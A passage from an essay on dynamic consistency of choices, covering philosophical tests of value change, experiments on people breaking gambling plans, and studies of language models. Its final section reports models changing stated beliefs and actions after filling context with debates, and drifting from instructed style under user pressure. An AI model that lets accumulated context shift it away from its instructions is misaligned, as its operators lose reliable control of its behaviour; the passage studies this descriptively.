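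A more promising test is whether the person at the start, if they understood the process that produced the shift, would accept it as a way of coming to want things. The drug creates a craving whether or not the life it leads to is any good, so most potential addicts would reject the process. Listening to music lets people hear patterns they previously missed, and a person could accept that as a way of acquiring tastes before they like the music. But repetition can also make people fond of a tune with little in it to hear, so even music can be a doubtful case.

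The test fits two deathbed examples of Pettigrew's. Bill, an atheist, has always valued facing death without religion, but at the end terror makes him want a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, goes to the Vatican to look at the art, and Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so deeply that she returns every day and comes to believe in God. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill is merely tempted and still has his old values, while Brenda's have changed. Bill would probably have rejected panic as a guide to his values, whereas Brenda might have accepted that great art could change hers.

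Accepting a process is less demanding than accepting its result. A prospective parent who dislikes the idea of putting family before friends may still think that getting to know a child is a good way to form an attachment. Pettigrew observes that if the test were whether people endorse their later preferences beforehand, many parents would fail it, and if they had to endorse them only afterwards, the addict would pass.

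The test also flags a case that would pass if only later approval counted. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The person comes to love the child and is glad about what the government did, but would have rejected its methods beforehand.

This test still relies on the earlier self, which now judges which ways of changing its values are acceptable rather than judging the final outcome. This smaller role allows for outcomes the earlier self did not expect. But a closed-minded person could reject every process that might change them, and someone raised in a cult might accept only bad ones. The test is therefore better used as a reason to adjust the weights than as a rule for setting them.

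### What this means for binding and planning

The value of blocking the way up from step 1 depends on whose evaluation counts. By the first evaluation, the block is worth up to 0.60 to a sophisticated agent, as before. If each self that will exist gets equal weight, the block is worth only 0.30, the difference between −0.64 and −0.34. By the last evaluation, it is worth nothing, because the last self values its own position at −0.64 whichever step it ends up on. If only the current evaluation counts, the agent should accept a loss of up to 0.60 on step 0 to install the block, and up to another 0.60 on step 1 to remove it. An idealised evaluation would justify binding the agent only against changes that it ranks as corruption.

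Burri uses two pension decisions to show how much the weights matter. Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, because he is more closely connected to his current self than to his retired one. Fernanda has the same choice, but she wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same argument, she should bind herself to buying portraits.

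Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since its only strict requirement is that the weights add up to 1. Burri objects that the theory would allow almost anything else too, so it offers limited help to someone who doesn't know what to do. She doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

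A combined evaluation more clearly helps an agent keep to a plan. With equal weights, the agent on step 1 ranks stopping above climbing, so it can stop without acting against the ranking it uses to choose. Gustafsson's objection to the most literal kind of resolute choice then doesn't apply. The potential addict could stop for the same reason. If the numbers in the two columns are comparable, stopping is better at the second node as long as the earlier self has more than 3/13 (about 23%) of the weight. But the person at the second node must still give the earlier self that weight, and a drug that changes what they want may also change how much they care about their earlier self.

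## How people and language models choose as context accumulates

How much weight people give to plans they made earlier is partly an empirical question. To show dynamic inconsistency, a study must record what people plan or prefer at the start and what they choose later, and rule out that they learned anything relevant in between. Losing a bet doesn't count as new information if the person has already said what they would do after losing. Lotito also excludes involuntary errors, which matters in practice because people often answer the same question differently on two occasions.

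### Planned, final and isolated choices

Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues measured this background inconsistency in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (2000). Students moved up a decision tree on a computer. At each of four stages they could stop and take 4 cents, or pay 1 cent for an 84% chance of moving up. At the top, they chose between a sure payment and a gamble that would either win them a larger sum or make them do a batch of tedious additions. In most of the experiments, the sure payment was 50 cents and the prize was $1.20.

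The students made this last choice in three ways. For the planned choice, they decided at the bottom of the tree, and the computer carried out their decision if they reached the top. For the final choice, they decided after reaching the top, on trials where they had not planned. For the isolated choice, they saw only the last stage.

In three experiments, planned and final choices about the same problem differed in 31%, 45% and 37% of pairs. But when students made the same kind of choice twice, their answers differed in 18% to 32% of pairs. Dynamic inconsistency therefore added between 5 and 17 percentage points to the rate of changes that would have happened anyway.

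The changes also went in different directions. At Indiana University, students given the 50-cent alternative took the gamble in 56% of planned choices and 48% of final ones. At Purdue, the figures were 62% and 67%. To explain this, Busemeyer and colleagues suppose that rewards and punishments both carry more weight as they get closer, but at different rates for different people. That fits both results, though a theory that allows changes in either direction can fit more results than one that predicts a single direction.

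Students' final choices differed from their isolated ones about as often as their answers differed when the same choice was repeated. The students who reached the top seem to have ignored how they got there, as separability requires. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden found the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which each person made only one choice.

This is weak evidence against resolute choice, because the students who made a final choice had no plan to keep to on that trial. In another version, students planned at the bottom of a tree and chose again at the top of the same tree. They changed their answer 23% of the time at Purdue and 27% at Indiana, compared with 22% and 19% for students who stated a plan twice. Students who chose as they had planned may have been keeping to their plan, or just remembering what they had said a few minutes before.

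### After a win or a loss

Everyone who reached the top of that tree had been lucky at every stage, so the experiment could not show how bad luck affects choices. Barkan and Busemeyer, in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, studied both good and bad luck using two gambles. Participants had to play the first, but could choose whether to play the second. Before the first gamble, they said whether they would take the second if they won and if they lost. They then played the first gamble and chose again.

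Many people changed their minds about the second gamble after seeing the result of the first, even though they had already considered that result. They became more cautious than they had planned after a win and more willing to gamble after a loss. Barkan, Danziger and colleagues discuss a common explanation in *Framing reference points*, which is that people consider the second gamble separately when planning, but combine it with the first result once they have experienced that result. On this explanation, someone who is $10 down sees the second gamble as a chance to get back to zero.

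*Gambling for redemption* reports three experiments in which people were more likely to gamble after bad luck than after good luck, although what they could still win or lose was the same. This violates separability. For most participants, a wish to make up for the bad luck explained the choices better than a shift in the point from which they measured gains and losses. The experiments tested whether irrelevant past events affect a choice, not whether people depart from their plans.

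### Planning when to stop

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found a similar reversal among 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, most of them betting on exchange rates. When traders opened a position, they had to set one limit that would close it at a loss and another that would close it at a gain. They could later move either limit or close the position by hand.

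Of the traders, 46% usually planned to accept a smaller loss than gain before closing a position, while 32% usually planned the opposite. The rest usually set equal limits, the brokerage's default. But traders most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a profitable one by closing it before it reached the gain limit. With borrowed money included, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points wider than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points wider than its gain limit.

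These records cover millions of trades made with real money, but they don't rule out learning. Price changes can give traders new information, although half the positions lasted less than four hours. Traders also knew they could change the limits, so they may not have thought hard about them.

The laboratory experiment removed both problems. Heimer and colleagues offered 295 people a fair gamble that would either double or lose a 50-cent stake. One group could play once. A second group received $13 and could play up to 26 times, stopping whenever they liked. A third group could also play up to 26 times, but first had to set a gain limit and a loss limit that they could not change.

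Of those in the third group who chose to play, 84% set a smaller loss limit than gain limit. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. People in the second group, who decided as they went, did the reverse and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it. The third group's plans would have left 48.6% of players with a loss and 39.5% with a gain, whereas 35.8% of the second group lost money and 48.1% made some. Because every gamble was fair, a strategy that wins more often than it loses must have a larger average loss than average gain.

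The planners and the free choosers were different people, so this comparison doesn't show anyone breaking their own plan. A follow-up with 149 people did show this. Participants set their limits before learning whether the limits would be binding. Among those who could override their limits and reached one, 80.7% went on gambling. This figure leaves out anyone who abandoned their plan by stopping early.

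### Why a good plan stops looking good

Heimer and colleagues explain the results with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give too much weight to small chances and care less about each further dollar gained or lost. In an invented example of how this produces a reversal, a person can play two fair gambles, each of which wins or loses $10, and can stop after the first. A total gain of *x* dollars is worth √*x* to them, and a total loss of *x* dollars is worth −√*x*. They treat a 25% chance as 35% and a 50% chance as 45%.

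| Plan | Possible results | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Don't play | $0 | 0 |
| Continue only after a win | +$20 (25%), $0 (25%), −$10 (50%) | 0.14 |
| Continue only after a loss | +$10 (50%), $0 (25%), −$20 (25%) | −0.14 |
| Play both whatever happens | +$20 (25%), $0 (50%), −$20 (25%) | 0 |

At the start, continuing only after a win looks best because the person overweights the small chance of $20. If they win the first gamble, stopping with $10 is worth √10, or 3.16, while a 50% chance of $20 is worth 0.45 × √20, or 2.01, so they stop. If they lose the first gamble, stopping is worth −3.16 and continuing is worth −2.01, so they continue. They end up following the third plan, which at the start looked worse than not playing.

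This person values money as much as before. The chance of winning $20 has risen from 25% to 50%, as the plan allowed for, but the person no longer overweights it. This problem is therefore closer to Allais's paradox than to the potential addict's reversed ranking. If Barkan and Busemeyer are right that experience changes the point from which people measure gains and losses, their participants are closer to the addict, because they see the same outcome differently before and after the first gamble.

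Heimer and colleagues tested part of their explanation by offering 148 new participants a choice between a sure payment and two one-off lotteries. One lottery had the same distribution of outcomes that the plans in the main experiment would have produced, and the other had the distribution that the actual choices produced. About three-quarters took a lottery, and 77% of those chose the one based on the plans. This suggests people like a small chance of a large gain even when they make only one decision.

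It is harder to say whether the plan or the later choice is the mistake, since the theory attributes both to distorted judgement. Heimer and colleagues asked 160 people, after the first round, to state the most they would be willing to lose and to gain in total. When the decision to continue was framed this way, people's choices matched the usual plan, with gain limits two to three times as large as loss limits. The researchers take this as support for judging people by their plans. But the new question closely resembles the one that planners answer, so it may have just put people back in a planning frame of mind. The result shows that the later preference is fragile, which is some reason to discount it, but not that the earlier one is correct.

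### Which rule people follow

Someone who breaks a plan was not resolute, but researchers often can't tell from choices alone which rule a person was following. In the two-gamble example, a naive person and a resolute person both value the game at 0.14 and start playing. They differ only in what they do after the first gamble. A sophisticated person foresees the third plan, values the game at −0.14, and refuses to play unless they can bind themselves. Researchers therefore need to know both how people value the whole game and what they do during it.

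The economists John Hey and Gianna Lotito (2009) collected both kinds of evidence for *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*. They classed most subjects as either naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common, and very few as sophisticated. Hey and Luca Panaccione (2011), in *Dynamic Decision Making: What Do People Do?*, used a different task, in which people divided money between risky options in stages. Among subjects whose preferences could produce a conflict, they classed the majority as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive.

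The two studies agree that many people behave resolutely but disagree about almost everything else, perhaps partly because it is hard to identify which rule a person follows. Researchers must first estimate the person's preferences and then work out which rule would turn them into the observed choices. If those preferences fit expected utility theory, all three rules lead to the same actions. If the estimate is slightly wrong, someone who no longer wants to depart from a plan may look like someone who wants to but resists.

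Heimer and colleagues' results suggest that some people are sophisticated about gambling. People were 13 percentage points more likely to start when they could set binding limits than when they had to decide as they went. The researchers checked several other explanations. People weren't playing just to avoid wasting the effort of planning, because asking them to set their limits after deciding to play made no difference. They also didn't find the task with limits any simpler.

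Yet people were just as willing to start when they could override their limits as when they could not. Most seem to have expected to stick to their limits, but most of those who reached one overrode it. Like the Philippine savers and smokers who signed contracts they did not keep, they knew they might need a limit but misjudged what kind would work.

Roughly a fifth of those who reached a limit they could override stopped there. They may have resisted a wish to continue, but some may have wanted to stop. To show that someone acted against a present preference, a study would have to measure what they preferred when they stopped, and asking them could change the answer. The same act would also be expected if they valued having kept to a plan or, as Machina proposed, took into account the risks they had already run.

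The classifications make it hard to maintain that no one can follow a plan once separability would favour departing from it. But the number of resolute people does not show whether resoluteness is rational, just as the number of naive gamblers does not justify naivety. Gustafsson could accept every result and still hold that people who act against their preferences make a mistake.

### Whether choosing changes what people want

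In these gambling studies, people's choices responded to luck, whereas on the ladder, climbing itself makes the agent want to climb higher. Psychologists have long claimed that people value an option more after choosing it. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two as a gift, and asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one.

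*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person rates two mugs at 6 each but really values one at 7 and the other at 5. They will probably choose the one they value at 7. If their second ratings are accurate, the chosen mug rises by 1 and the rejected mug falls by 1. The gap between the ratings grows by 2 points because the choice reflected a preference that the first ratings missed.

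One correction is to have another group rate the mugs twice before choosing. Their choices reflect the same hidden preferences but cannot have affected either rating. If the gap in ratings between the chosen and rejected mugs grows by 2 in this group and by 2.5 among people who choose after the first rating and before the second, choosing accounts for 0.5. Another correction is to have people choose blindly, so that their choices cannot reflect what they already liked.

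Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined the results of studies designed to avoid the artefact and still found an effect. So choosing probably does change preferences, but by less than the early experiments suggested. This change need not cause dynamic inconsistency, because someone who likes their chosen course more after choosing it will find it easier to carry out. The change makes a plan harder to follow only when the plan requires a change of direction, as when someone who has come to like climbing must stop on step 1.

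### Language models

A language model generates text in response to its context, which consists of the instructions, messages and documents it has received and the text it has already written. The four recent studies below examine how a model's answers change as its context grows or varies. None of them has a model make a plan and then lets the model carry it out, so none directly tests dynamic consistency.

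The first question is whether a model has a stable ranking to start from. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, repeated choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, in that they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and all of the models disliked risk. But a model could value an investment differently if it appeared elsewhere in the list, or if the list also included a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others.

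Such changes mostly affected the strength of a preference, not its direction. A model scores each possible answer, and the gap between two scores determines how often it gives each one. At a standard setting, a gap of 2 means the model picks the better-scoring option 88% of the time. If an irrelevant third option reduces the gap to 1, the figure falls to 73%, but the ranking stays the same. The change would often be enough to reverse a choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. Buchanan and Foster varied the options but not the history before them, so their results provide a baseline for studying accumulated context.

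In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether computer code was ready for use, whether comments were acceptable and whether meals were healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements on other items. In the tilted histories, either 90% of the earlier answers were "yes" or 90% were "no".

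The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by about twice as much on items a model was initially uncertain about. Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the prevailing answer, but the average score is negative, which under the paper's definition would indicate a shift away from it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because about 7% of responses could not be read as a yes or no, and the effect nearly vanishes under the least favourable assumption about them.

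These histories change the relevant facts less than a debate or a document does, since a verdict on one meal is little evidence about another. But Temkit measured only judgements, and the effect was the same after 5 earlier answers as after 50. An agent on the ladder raises its ideal with every step, whereas these models' judgements shifted a little at first and then no further. That makes an endless series of small departures less likely, at least for this kind of judgement.

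Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found much larger changes. They asked each model the same question before and after a task that filled its context. They recorded its stated answers and its actions, such as booking a vegan restaurant after being asked about veganism. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers and 40.6% of its actions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its answers and 40.0% of its actions.

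Reading political texts had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The six models tested changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their stated answers when they looked up material themselves. In the persuasion tests, stated answers changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

This study goes further than Temkit's because it includes actions. But debates and books supply new arguments and facts, so a model that changes its answer after hearing a good argument may be learning. The models also had not said at the start what they would do if they met such arguments.

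Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether models drift further from their instructions as a conversation gets longer. In one task, Llama 3.1 (in two sizes) and Qwen2 7B had to keep to a formal style and a fixed format for eight turns while a user increasingly asked for the opposite. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities for the next piece of text differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a faithful follower of the original goal. The difference fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing without limit. In simulated customer conversations, reminding the models of the goal lowered the difference, with the estimated level for the smaller Llama model falling from 20.4 to 17.6.

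Eight turns is a short span for detecting slow drift. Some of the evidence for a steady level is open to the same kind of objection as Brehm's experiment. Dongre and colleagues checked whether high readings tended to be followed by falls, but random error in the readings would also produce this pattern. The distance from GPT-4.1 reflects differences in how the two models write, not what either prefers.

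Heimer and colleagues' follow-up could be adapted to test dynamic consistency in a language model. The model would first state whether it would stop gambling after each possible run of wins and losses, then play, free to depart from that plan. Researchers could also give it the same history without the plan, or the last gamble alone. Memory and practice confound such comparisons in people, but a model can be started afresh each time. Researchers could therefore check whether it departs from its plan more often than it changes its answer to an identical question, and whether having the plan in its context affects its choices.
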